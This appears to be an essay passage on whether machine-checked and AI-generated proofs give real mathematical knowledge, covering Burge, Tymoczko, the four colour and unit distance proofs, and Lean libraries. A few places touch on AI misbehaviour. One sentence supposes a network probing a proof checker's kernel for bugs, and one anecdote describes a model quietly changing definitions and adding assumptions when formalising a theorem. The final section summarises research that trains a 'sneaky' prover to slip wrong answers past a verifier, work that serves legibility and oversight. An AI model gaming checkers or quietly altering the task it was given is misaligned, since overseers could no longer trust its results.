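The requirement comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a structure "whose reproduction is an easy task" is called a proof. He held that people must be able to tell for certain whether two proofs are the same. Suppose someone proves that 7,000 + 5,000 = 12,000 by drawing 12,000 strokes. Someone copying the strokes may miss one without either person noticing, so they cannot tell whether they have the same proof. Wittgenstein used this kind of objection against Bertrand Russell, whose logical notation makes even simple sums extremely long.

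Wittgenstein also insisted that a calculation is not an experiment. Shelley Stillwell, whom Secco and Pereira discuss, explains the difference by what happens when someone repeats the procedure. The same experiment may have a different result the second time, but if a multiplication does, someone has made a mistake. By this test, computers calculate rather than experiment. If a rerun of Appel and Haken's program rejected a configuration that had passed before, people would look for a fault in the machine or the program.

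Stuart Shanker used Wittgenstein's distinction to reach a more extreme conclusion than Tymoczko's. He argued in 1987 that Appel and Haken had only described an experimental procedure, so their solution to the four colour problem was empirical and not a proof. Secco and Pereira reply that a description of a program can serve as a rule. It specifies exactly what to calculate, and anyone could in principle follow it by hand. Appel had defended the proof similarly in 1984, calling it "easily replicable" because it uses a few simple algorithms that an interested reader can program again.

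Part of the disagreement is about the word "survey", which Tymoczko used both for taking in a proof at a glance and for checking it line by line. Following O. Bradley Bassler, Secco and Pereira call a proof locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can see why steps of this kind are enough to prove the theorem. They consider the four colour proof globally surveyable, even though no human can check all its steps. This distinction doesn't help with the bot's proof. Appel and Haken knew the rule their program used to produce its cases, but nobody knows how the bot chose its steps. People can understand only the checker and the rules it applies.

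### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician produces a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. He took worries about mistakes to be worries about whether there is a correct proof. This is a good answer to the claim that the meaning of "proof" has changed, but it doesn't answer the rest of Tymoczko's argument. People still need some reason to believe that the computer's proof is correct, and that reason may be empirical.

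Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer's part in a proof involves something empirical, but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper believes the answer only if they also believe they made no slips and read their own digits correctly. These are beliefs about a particular event in the physical world. If they are right, people have always known theorems with long calculations partly on empirical grounds, and the four colour theorem wasn't the first such theorem.

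Stillwell objects on Wittgenstein's behalf that understanding a method of proof isn't a belief about particular marks on paper. That is true, but a person can fully understand long multiplication and still doubt the result of a particular calculation, and Detlefsen and Luker's argument requires only that doubt.

Edward Swart, a mathematician whose work Appel and Haken had cited when they announced their proof, took the opposite view. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. He divided a proof by cases into three tasks: showing that the theorem holds if every case has a certain property, showing that the list of cases is complete, and showing that each case does have the property. The third task may be easy enough to do in one's head or so long that it needs a computer, but the structure of the proof is the same.

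Yet Swart also proposed a category between conjectures and theorems, which he called agnograms, for statements that people have checked as well as they can without reaching the assurance of a theorem. The two proposals are compatible if "a priori" describes the mathematical truth and "agnogram" describes how sure people are of it.

In 2008 Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know such theorems only a posteriori, but he didn't infer that they are less certain. He thought a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a mathematician's. Kempe's false proof supports him, since mathematicians long believed it on what looked like a priori grounds.

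"Experiment" describes extensive calculation much better than it describes running a proof checker. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, pointed out that such calculations suggested the Riemann Hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. They tested instances of a general claim, and the next instance could always have been an exception. A checker that accepts a proof has gone through every step, so no further instances need testing. Paulson concludes that people have to be pragmatic and let machines amplify human reasoning, and that doing so does not make mathematics empirical.

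### Burge's comparison with memory

Tyler Burge disputed Tymoczko's third step in 1998, denying that people who accept a computer's result need a premise about the reliability of computers. Duede and Davey present and defend his argument in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*.

Anyone who works through a long proof has to rely on memory. Halfway through, a mathematician may wonder whether she has already proved a certain lemma, remember that she has, and go on. She infers the theorem from the lemma without adding "my memory is usually reliable" as a premise. If she needed that premise, her written proof would have to include a claim about her memory. Burge held that she is entitled to rely on her memory without testing it first, as long as she has no reason to doubt it.

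Burge called memory a resource for reason. Eyesight is also one when someone uses it to read a proof, but a thermometer is not, because it supplies new information about the world instead of helping a person reason. He put Appel and Haken's computer in the same category as memory because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster and without getting tired. They understood the method well enough to say, at any point in the run, which configuration the computer was testing and how, so they could accept its results on the same terms as their own earlier work.

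Duede and Davey describe the program as testing whether each configuration could be coloured with four colours, the misunderstanding mentioned in the section on the four colour theorem. This mistake doesn't damage the argument, because Appel and Haken understood the reducibility test equally well.

A justification can be a priori in this sense without being certain. If Appel and Haken had learned that the computer was faulty, they would have lost their justification, just as the mathematician would if she learned that her memory was unreliable. But on Burge's view, they didn't need evidence beforehand that the computer was working. Engineers did have to test it, but Duede and Davey treat these tests as establishing that the machine can carry out people's reasoning, not as part of the reason for believing the theorem.

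### Does the comparison hold?

Burge's views on computers extend his earlier account of testimony, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes. In 1993 he argued that people can have a priori justification for beliefs they acquire from others, and he already used the comparison with memory. Christensen and Kornblith attacked that account in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997), and most of their objections also apply to computers.

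One of their tests is to ask whether someone still has a justification after learning that a perception was a hallucination. A student who has proved Pythagoras's theorem with the help of a diagram can learn that she hallucinated the diagram and still have her proof. Ben believes there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him. If he learns that he hallucinated Mary's remark, he has no reason left to believe the sign is there. Someone who relies on a checker is in Ben's position, because if they learn that the word "accepted" never appeared on the screen, they have no reason left to believe the theorem.

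A defender of Burge can correctly reply that a false memory of a lemma does the same damage, but this only shows that remembered lemmas and computer results belong in the same category. Both could be empirical, as Detlefsen and Luker thought.

Christensen and Kornblith argue this point with the case of Annie, who remembers Pythagoras's theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. If relying on memory makes her belief a priori, then her belief that George Washington was President is a priori too, since she also remembers that. If the belief's status depends instead on whether she once proved the theorem or took another student's word for it, then two people with the same memories and abilities could differ in whether they know the theorem a priori. Christensen and Kornblith find both options unattractive, though they admit that philosophers can accept the second if they think justification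 can depend on facts a person no longer has access to.

They also argue that human memory reconstructs what people learned rather than simply storing it, and that people's other beliefs help to preserve a memory. In their example, Sam remembers that the Vikings reached America before Columbus only because this fits with many other things he believes about Vikings, most of which he got from a crackpot's book. Sam's belief was originally well founded, but Christensen and Kornblith think it no longer is. If empirical beliefs help to preserve a remembered lemma in a similar way, its justification is partly empirical.

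This last objection counts against human memory more than against computers. A disk normally returns the bits stored on it, whatever else it holds, so it comes closer than a brain to the purely preservative memory that Burge had in mind.

A more important difference is that the mathematician once proved the lemma she now remembers, but nobody has ever been through the computer's steps. Burge's argument still works only if understanding the method is as good as having carried it out. That seems reasonable for a simple method a person could apply to any single case, but hopeless for a method nobody understands.

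The comparison is more convincing than Burge's conclusion. It is hard to find a principle that makes long human proofs a priori and machine-checked ones empirical, but also hard to show that either kind is free of empirical grounds.

### When nobody understands the prover

Burge discussed a mathematical genius, much like Tymoczko's Simon, whose explanations nobody can follow. He denied that people have the same entitlement to believe the genius as Appel and Haken had to believe their computer. If the genius has always been right, people have inductive grounds for belief, because they expect past success to continue.

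Duede and Davey apply this to neural networks. They borrow two terms from Kathleen Creel. A program is algorithmically transparent if people know and understand its method, and structurally transparent if they can also see how the code carries it out. The procedure for training a neural network is transparent in both ways, and students write it as an exercise. The trained network is not, because people can look up every weight and still not know what rule the network follows.

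Their first claim is that nobody can gain a priori knowledge directly from the word of an opaque network. Suppose, to adapt their example, that someone trains a network to recognise reducible configurations, and it makes no mistakes on 10,000 test cases. It then approves all 1,482 configurations in Appel and Haken's published proof. With 95% confidence, the tests rule out only error rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake among the 1,482 is about 36%, and a single irreducible configuration would leave a gap in the proof. The network might also do worse on these configurations if they differ in kind from the test cases. More tests would help, but the evidence would still be inductive.

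People can do better if they can check the network's output. In 2023, researchers used a language model to find a large cap set, which is a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The new set has 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known before had 496. Duede and Davey are optimistic in writing that a mathematician can easily check it. Any two points determine the third that would break the rule, so a direct check must cover 130,816 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, this would take a mathematician 45 eight-hour days without a shortcut, so in practice a short program would do the check.

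Their second claim covers such programs, and also proofs like the bot's. Suppose the network stores a formal proof on a hard drive, and the proof is far too long for anyone to read. People can still write a transparent checker, which works through the proof as a person would. At any point in the run they could say something like "it is now testing whether inference 15,435 is a correct use of modus ponens". If the checker finds no errors, its result has the same standing as that of Appel and Haken's program:

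1. The checker carries out people's own reasoning, so they know a priori that a correct proof of X exists.
2. If there is a correct proof of X, then X is true.
3. They therefore know a priori that X is true.

The network's opacity doesn't matter when it supplies a proof, because the proof can be checked without trusting the network. If it outputs only a claim to have found a proof and cannot supply one, people have only inductive grounds for accepting the result.

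### What the second claim assumes

The first step requires a checker that people understand. HOL Light's kernel is a good candidate because it is only a few hundred lines long. Lean's kernel is harder to understand because it includes shortcuts such as fast arithmetic for large numbers. The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that people can overlook a missing test even in public code.

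That episode is awkward for Burge's view. People who saw Lean accept the disproof, and had no reason to distrust Lean, had the same kind of entitlement to believe it as they had for any other Lean theorem. They lost it when they heard about the bug. Burge can accept all this, since he never claimed the entitlement was infallible. But people then needed grounds to trust Lean again, and many of these were empirical: developers had repaired the kernel, and other programs had rechecked old proofs.

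Duede and Davey could answer that such evidence only removes a doubt, and that the reason for believing a theorem is still its proof. This position is consistent, but it becomes less attractive the more often people find bugs, because confidence in the theorem then depends more on the evidence. Georges Gonthier, who produced the formal proof of the four colour theorem, instead distinguishes between the proof and the program that checks it. He holds that whether a formal proof is valid is an objective mathematical fact, while people establish "empirically" that the checking program works, by running it on many inputs. He evidently didn't think that this made his proof any less of a proof.

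The second step assumes that the axioms are true, or at least that they prove only truths of the relevant kind. A checker can't establish this, but human proofs depend on axioms too. A priori knowledge of X covers only the formal statement. To know the answer to the original question, people also have to judge that the formal statement is faithful to it. They can do this by reading and thinking, which Burge would count as a priori, but they also need to have got the original question right.

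Whether the resulting knowledge is a priori makes little practical difference. Someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem needs to know how likely it is to be false. If an up-to-date kernel and an independent checker both accept its proof, that is very unlikely. Duede and Davey's distinction between relying on a neural network's output and relying on a checked proof is useful either way, because a network's good track record supports its next result only if that result resembles the earlier ones, whereas a checker tests the proof at hand.

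### Do people have to read a proof before they can believe it?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, published in the same year as Tymoczko's article, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs alone don't convince mathematicians. According to the paper, a mathematician with a new proof usually explains it to colleagues, who look for holes. If the proof survives, other people read a draft, referees examine it, and readers restate it in their own terms. Later they use the theorem in their own work, generalise it, and connect it with other results. Mathematicians believe a theorem after this process, and many published theorems never attract enough interest to complete it.

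De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were arguing against program verification, whose supporters hoped to prove that software does what it should. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, held that people could in principle work out everything a program does from its text by deduction alone. The three thought the proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to read, explain to a colleague or use for ideas elsewhere, so nobody would have a good reason to believe them. Tymoczko (1986) reprinted their essay next to his own article in an anthology on the philosophy of mathematics.

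If De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right, the bot's proof would be seriously in doubt, because nobody reads proofs of that kind. But they were thinking of readers who get bored, and a checker checks the last line of a proof as thoroughly as the first. They also overstate how dependable the social process is, since mathematicians were so slow to find the mistakes of Kempe and Tait. Fetzer, whose own objection was about physical machines, thought they had reached a sound conclusion for the wrong reason.

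Mathematicians can also accept a proof without reading it themselves. In the 2009 blog post *the four color theorem*, Lipton wrote that he believed Appel and Haken's result although he had not checked it himself. Most people who believe the theorem have not checked it either.

The later history of the theorem partly supports the social view. Lipton (2023) writes in *Four and More Colors of Mathematics* that full acceptance came only with simplified proofs that were largely independent of Haken's constructions. So people believed the result more firmly after others had reworked it, much as the three authors would have predicted. But the new proofs used computers for more of the work, which Lipton finds ironic, and left people less to read.

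Similarly, the rush to recheck Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was a social process with plenty of doubt, but people checked the statement and the software, and hardly anyone read the proof's code. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people want to test a result in several ways before they believe it, but wrong to assume that this requires someone to read the whole proof.

### Long human proofs

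Well before AI systems produced proofs that no single person had checked, mathematicians were relying on them. The standard example is the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Its original proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred mathematicians.

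Appel took Tymoczko's standard to be that a single mathematician could check the proof by hand in a lifetime of work. The classification may meet this standard, since a reader who managed five pages a day, 250 days a year, would finish 10,000 pages in eight years. But the experts who believed the theorem had read only some parts and trusted their colleagues about the rest, so their knowledge of the whole depended on evidence about other people's reliability. By Tymoczko's own reasoning, this knowledge is empirical. Their grounds are no better just because someone could have read the whole proof.

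Trusting colleagues also led to mistakes. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, rested on an unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004, with two volumes totaling more than 1,000 pages. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon handled a smaller case that had been missed because of a calculation error about one of the exceptional groups. Filling these gaps did not change the list of groups.

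If the proof consists of 500 articles and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that ruins the theorem, the chance that all 500 are free of such errors is below 1%. Experts who are confident in the classification must therefore think that most errors can be repaired without changing the list. This is plausible, because they had approached the groups from many directions, and an unknown group would probably have shown up somewhere. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan behind them was robust, as well as accepted proofs that turned out to be wrong.

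A formal proof is reliable for almost the opposite reason. Each of its steps has passed the same test, but it needn't have a robust plan, or any plan that people can recognise. If a bug let a bad step through, nobody could say in advance whether the proof could be repaired, because there may be no expert with a feel for how the argument works. Mathematicians can combine both kinds of support when they formalise a proof they already understand. Gonthier led a team that did this in 2012 for the odd order theorem, a 1963 result that the classification depends on and whose original proof is 255 pages long.

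Secco and Pereira recount how a Berkeley audience reacted when Haken's son gave a talk on the four colour proof in 1977. Appel recalled that people over forty could not be convinced that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not be convinced that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was. The younger group had the better argument, since most of the errors later found in the proof were in the part done by hand.

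## What is lost if nobody understands the proof?

People can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n<sup>2</sup>, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A proof by induction needs only the calculation that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n<sup>2</sup> gives (n + 1)<sup>2</sup>. This proves the theorem, but the squares may still look like a coincidence. A picture of n by n dots shows why they appear. Adding a row of n dots, a column of n dots and one dot in the corner forms an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number, and completes the next square.

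The explanation also leads to a theorem about cubes. Enlarging a cube in the same way takes layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, so these numbers add up to 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64. Someone who knew only that a checker had accepted the theorem about squares would have no reason to think of cubes.

### What people take from a proof

Yehuda Rav asked in a 1999 essay why mathematicians prove theorems. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) summarises his answer, which is that proofs contain methods, constructions, concepts and links to other problems, so people learn far more from a proof than its conclusion. Even a false proof can be valuable in this way. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was wrong, but later proofs relied on his colour swaps.

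Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers every mathematical question. No such machine can exist, because arithmetic is undecidable, but suppose Francis Guthrie had owned one in 1852. He could have asked whether four colours are enough for every map and learned at once that they are. He would not have learned about Kempe chains, discharging or any method for colouring an actual map.

However, a machine that answers every question can also supply proofs. Guthrie could ask whether the theorem has a formal proof, and then ask for the shortest one symbol by symbol (or the alphabetically first, if several are equally short). If the formal language has 50 symbols, six yes-or-no questions are enough for each symbol in the proof. Like the recipient of the bot's proof, he would end up with a valid proof that may be far too long to read. So a proof provides what Rav valued only if people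 can follow it.

Appel and Haken's proof met this condition better than the bot's proof does. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls that Haken told a congress in 1978 that a computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Haken could joke about this because people knew the proof's strategy, as they did for Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

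William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that understanding was the whole purpose of mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) quotes a 1994 essay in which Thurston wrote that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to meet and succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy*, by Bessis, quotes a later remark by Thurston that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters less for what it states than for the ideas people developed while trying to prove it.

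### Does every theorem have an explanation?

Thurston gave a good reason to look for explanations, but there may not always be one that people can understand. Some theorems have no short proof in a given formal system. There may be no explanation for why the fifth Schur number is 160 beyond the two-petabyte proof, produced by a computer search, that rules out 161. If mathematicians accepted only what they could explain, they might never know such facts.

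Tao comes close to making this demand. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a checker has accepted it. Authors who use machines can meet this standard. According to Gamburd, Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his machine-assisted work with Levent Alpöge on fluid equations to Tao in half an hour by telephone. But Alpöge could not yet fully explain his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis when he released it. Hindustan Times reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called the release "frankly completely outrageous", while Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended it and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

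Tao's rule makes sense for journal articles, which are supposed to teach their readers something. It would be too strict for releasing proofs, because explaining a proof may take many people years, and they can't start until they have it. A proof can also be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis, and a checked proof of the hypothesis would let them drop that assumption even if nobody could explain the proof.

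It is hard to say how often machine proofs will lack explanations. Gamburd expects AI systems to produce proofs that nobody could understand in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that a checker accepts, whether or not people can read them. But he also describes a more encouraging prediction by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. Sarnak proposes asking a prover to settle the Ramanujan conjecture, a claim about a certain sequence of whole numbers, without any outside data or theory. He expects it to fail, and to fail on most other theorems whose known proofs draw on large theories. If he is right, a machine that proves such theorems needs the theories too, and people may be able to learn from how it uses them. The language models behind the recent results can't take this test because their training data already includes the literature.

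A proof that nobody can follow is only weak evidence that its theorem has no explanation. *Even more on AI and math*, a blog post by a computer scientist, is about a problem that its author posed in 2015 and nobody had solved. A colleague gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which worked for nearly an hour and returned a proof of more than seven pages. The author works in the area but couldn't see the idea behind the proof or keep its notation in mind, and decided it would be easier to prove the theorem from scratch. The author's own proof is two pages long and gives a slightly stronger result. ChatGPT helped mainly by showing which answer to aim for.

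### The unit distance problem

A group of mathematicians managed to understand a far more important machine proof in May 2026. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

A rescaled grid does better. Each grid point corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are √m apart if their difference a + bi satisfies a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> = m. For m = 5 there are 8 such differences, including 1 + 2i and 2 − i. For m = 5 × 13 there are 16, and for m = 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 there are 32. If the grid is shrunk so that √1,105 becomes one unit, every point that isn't near the edge has 32 neighbours at distance 1.

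Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours but requires a much larger grid, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n<sup>1+δ</sup> once n is large enough.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. On the same day, nine mathematicians who had already seen the proof published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), also includes a commentary by each of them.

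The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, in which each number has f coordinates and each coordinate is a point in the plane. It chose systems in which two numbers that are distance 1 apart in one coordinate are distance 1 apart in all of them. The construction collects the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a certain distance of a centre, then keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives n points in the plane.

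The improvement comes from letting f grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that each additional coordinate multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours at distance 1 by 2. Then there are n = 1,000<sup>f</sup> points, each with about 2<sup>f</sup> neighbours. Since 2 is about 1,000<sup>0.1</sup>, each point has about n<sup>0.1</sup> neighbours, which gives roughly n<sup>1.1</sup> pairs. That would refute the conjecture, as would any fixed factor above 1 in place of 2.

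Number theory supplies this factor. Among the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and such splittings create the neighbours. In a system with f coordinates, a suitable prime splits into f pairs of factors, so the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with f. But the gain can be cancelled if unique factorisation fails too badly or the numbers in the system are spread too thinly. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of systems that limits both problems while the prime continues to split completely. Number theorists had known how to build such sequences, called class field towers, since the 1960s.

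### What the nine mathematicians changed and recognised

The model's proof used many different primes, each once. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that a high power of a single prime is enough, and the published version uses only the prime 101. This removed the need to balance the number of splitting primes against the spread of the numbers, a part of the original argument that Alon and colleagues call "unnecessarily subtle". They also simplified the notation by building their tower in steps of degree 2 instead of 3. Possible "nuisances" with degree 2 appear in the model's recorded reasoning, but these caused no trouble.

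The complete argument now fits into a few pages. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check a longer one. The simplification also weakens the result, because the simplest choices only improve the exponent from 1 to about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. That is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, but Sawin had to refine the argument separately to reach 1.014.

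The mathematicians traced most of the ingredients to earlier work:

- Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used splitting primes in a similar way to produce numbers with special properties.
- Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown that class field towers can be infinite.
- Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely.

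The new idea was to let the number systems grow. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite related work, and points out that a human author who knew of that work would have been obliged to cite it.

Sawin also explains why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives the same bound as the Gaussian integers, so nothing suggested that larger systems would help. He also considers two related problems, unit distances in three dimensions and the smallest possible number of different distances among n points, and finds serious obstacles to using the method for either. These explanations are very useful to anyone who wants to build on the proof, although they aren't needed to confirm the theorem.

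Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but it contains no powerful new geometric tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts would have expected to learn much more from a proof that Erdős was right.

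Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. His list for this proof starts with "look for a counterexample" and later recommends a sequence of larger and larger number systems. He guesses that the whole list would be fairly short. If so, this proof was an easy one to digest, and the nine mathematicians' success with it doesn't show that people could digest the bot's proof, which might need a list of hints as long as a book.

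### More proofs than readers

Tao uses "digestion" to mean other mathematicians absorbing a result and making it part of their own work, and he places it in a sequence of five stages. Someone generates a proof, verifies it, and writes it up clearly. The community then digests and accepts it, and eventually the result enters the textbooks, often in a more general form and with a better proof. AI has sped up the early stages much more than the later ones, which depend on volunteers. Tao expects proofs to pile up at each stage and calls this "proof indigestion".

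Some of this has already happened. He reports that a website for problems posed by Erdős contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that in a substantial number of cases no expert has offered to vouch for them. Several people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand one manuscript and write a readable account of it, one person would need about 29 working years for all 722. Thousands of mathematicians could share the work, but each manuscript needs someone who knows its field, and those people have their own research to do. Even if all the manuscripts had Lean proofs, that would complete only the second of Tao's stages.

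Experts who read such papers find problems that a proof checker does not test for. The ten results that OpenAI published in August all had Lean proofs. Scientific American reports that experts who went through the accompanying paper of nearly 250 pages found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. This is unfair, and it also hides where the ideas came from and what else they are good for.

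*Even more on AI and math* suggests that keeping up with AI would take more human mathematicians, but doubts that universities will hire them. Tao would give mathematicians less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and rewriting.

### Unreadable code in shared libraries

A dispute among Lean users in early 2026 was also partly about credit. Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal for finding the densest packings of equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, and members of the Mathlib community had spent years formalizing her proofs. The company Math Inc then used AI to finish a formal proof of about 200,000 lines. According to Bessis, the company had drawn on the community's work and stopped communicating before its announcement.

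The Lean users complained that other people could hardly build on this code. Bessis quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who uses "canonization" to mean turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable library material. The work is slow and often changes the definitions, sometimes even the theorem. It brings little recognition once a company has announced the first formal proof. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proof, feared that AI companies would turn the area into a "radioactive wasteland". The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that a report Viazovska later helped write distinguishes code that a kernel accepts from code that people can read, maintain and reuse.

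Kevin Buzzard was less sure that bad code matters. In *sloplib*, a discussion among Lean users, Buzzard (2026) asked what would go wrong if AI filled a copy of Mathlib with proofs ten times as long as necessary. Mathlib grows so slowly that Lean users can't use it to state the problems of some research areas, so AI systems can't try to solve those problems in Lean. He admitted he had no coherent argument against the plan.

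The replies gave him several:

- Joseph Myers expected the excess to multiply. If each layer of a theory is ten times too long, three layers make it a thousand times too long.
- Chris Henson thought that people would have to check machine-written definitions with great care. Buzzard agreed but didn't expect this to take long.
- Chris Birkbeck worried that nobody would bother to write a good version of something that already existed in a bad one.
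- Shreyas Srinivas had asked an AI model to formalise a well-known theorem about computer networks, and it kept adding strong assumptions or changing the definitions. Buzzard asked how he knew that a better model wouldn't solve this.

Better models did arrive, and nine months after this discussion, several checkers accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis despite its messy code. So bad code doesn't prevent machines from proving great theorems. The proof is weaker evidence about libraries, since its code served only a few theorems and relied on Mathlib's carefully written definitions.

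Bad code does more harm in definitions than in proofs. A later proof in Lean uses the statement of an earlier theorem, not its proof, so an ugly proof does little harm if people can read the statement. But a clumsy definition affects everything built on it. Bessis expects formal mathematics to divide into a readable layer, such as Mathlib, and a layer of "Mathslop", results known to be correct through proofs no human has understood. Mathslop could still be quite useful if people wrote or carefully checked its definitions.

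### Can machines do the digesting?

People were trying to make machine proofs readable long before language models. In 2013 Mohan Ganesalingam and Gowers presented a program that solved elementary problems, mostly about distances in abstract spaces, and wrote solutions that were hard to tell from a human's. They designed it to reason in steps that a person would take, so its reasoning needed little translation to become a readable proof.

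Current models solve much harder problems and write fluently, but their reasoning may not resemble a human's. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) tested this on Euclid's *Elements* by comparing which earlier propositions the proofs cite. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human ones, and AI and human proofs diverged more often on propositions with more complex proofs. A reader may find an unfamiliar approach just as clear, so these differences don't show that the AI proofs are harder to follow.

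Tao complains that AI-generated proofs often dwell on trivial points and cover the new ideas too briefly. He also warns against too much polish. Human authors tend to leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down.

Even so, the write-ups can be good enough for referees. Tao describes a test in which the First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Experts judged both the mathematics and the exposition, and for seven of the problems they found at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. But referees are specialists, and a solution that satisfies them may still teach other readers very little.

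Machines can also produce shorter formal proofs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that formalised the unit distance result in 14,831 lines of Lean, while another system, Aleph Prover, needed roughly 33,000. Both versions assume the same two earlier theorems without proof, so the comparison is fair. But a shorter proof can have denser lines, so the line counts don't show which version a person would find easier to understand.

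AI systems have also begun to reuse each other's ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI released a preprint claiming that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ in colour. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) applies part of that preprint's argument to a single colour and gets a theorem about how many of any n points can be chosen with no two a unit apart. According to the acknowledgements, this observation, the text and the Lean proof were produced with Claude, and an OpenAI model audited the manuscript. A method thus passed from one problem to another, which is much of what Tao means by digestion, though people may have needed to understand very little of the method.

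## Does the same standard work for the reasoning of neural networks?

People may want to justify an answer that a neural network gives, or a claim about how the network behaves. A checked proof justifies the answer even if, as Duede and Davey stress, nobody knows what rule the network follows. But the proof is almost no evidence of how the network behaves. The network may fail on the next problem, or it may have looked for bugs in the proof checker's kernel before it found a valid proof.

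A claim about a network's behaviour might be, for example, that it answers at least 95% of a certain kind of question correctly. A trained network is a fixed calculation, so this can be a mathematical statement, and running the network on every possible input would prove it. Usually there are far too many inputs to do this. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs that are only ten tokens long.

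### Answers without a formal proof

Most answers from AI systems don't come with a formal proof, but an ordinary explanation can still help if a weaker reader is able to check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model to write such explanations for grade-school maths problems. They took the idea from interactive proofs, but their prover and verifier are both language models, and in the main experiment the verifier is a thousandth of the prover's size. Each round of training goes as follows:

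1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples come from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover is told at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then go into the verifier's training data.

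The researchers also trained a prover only to get the answers right. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution got slower and made more mistakes. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end they were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

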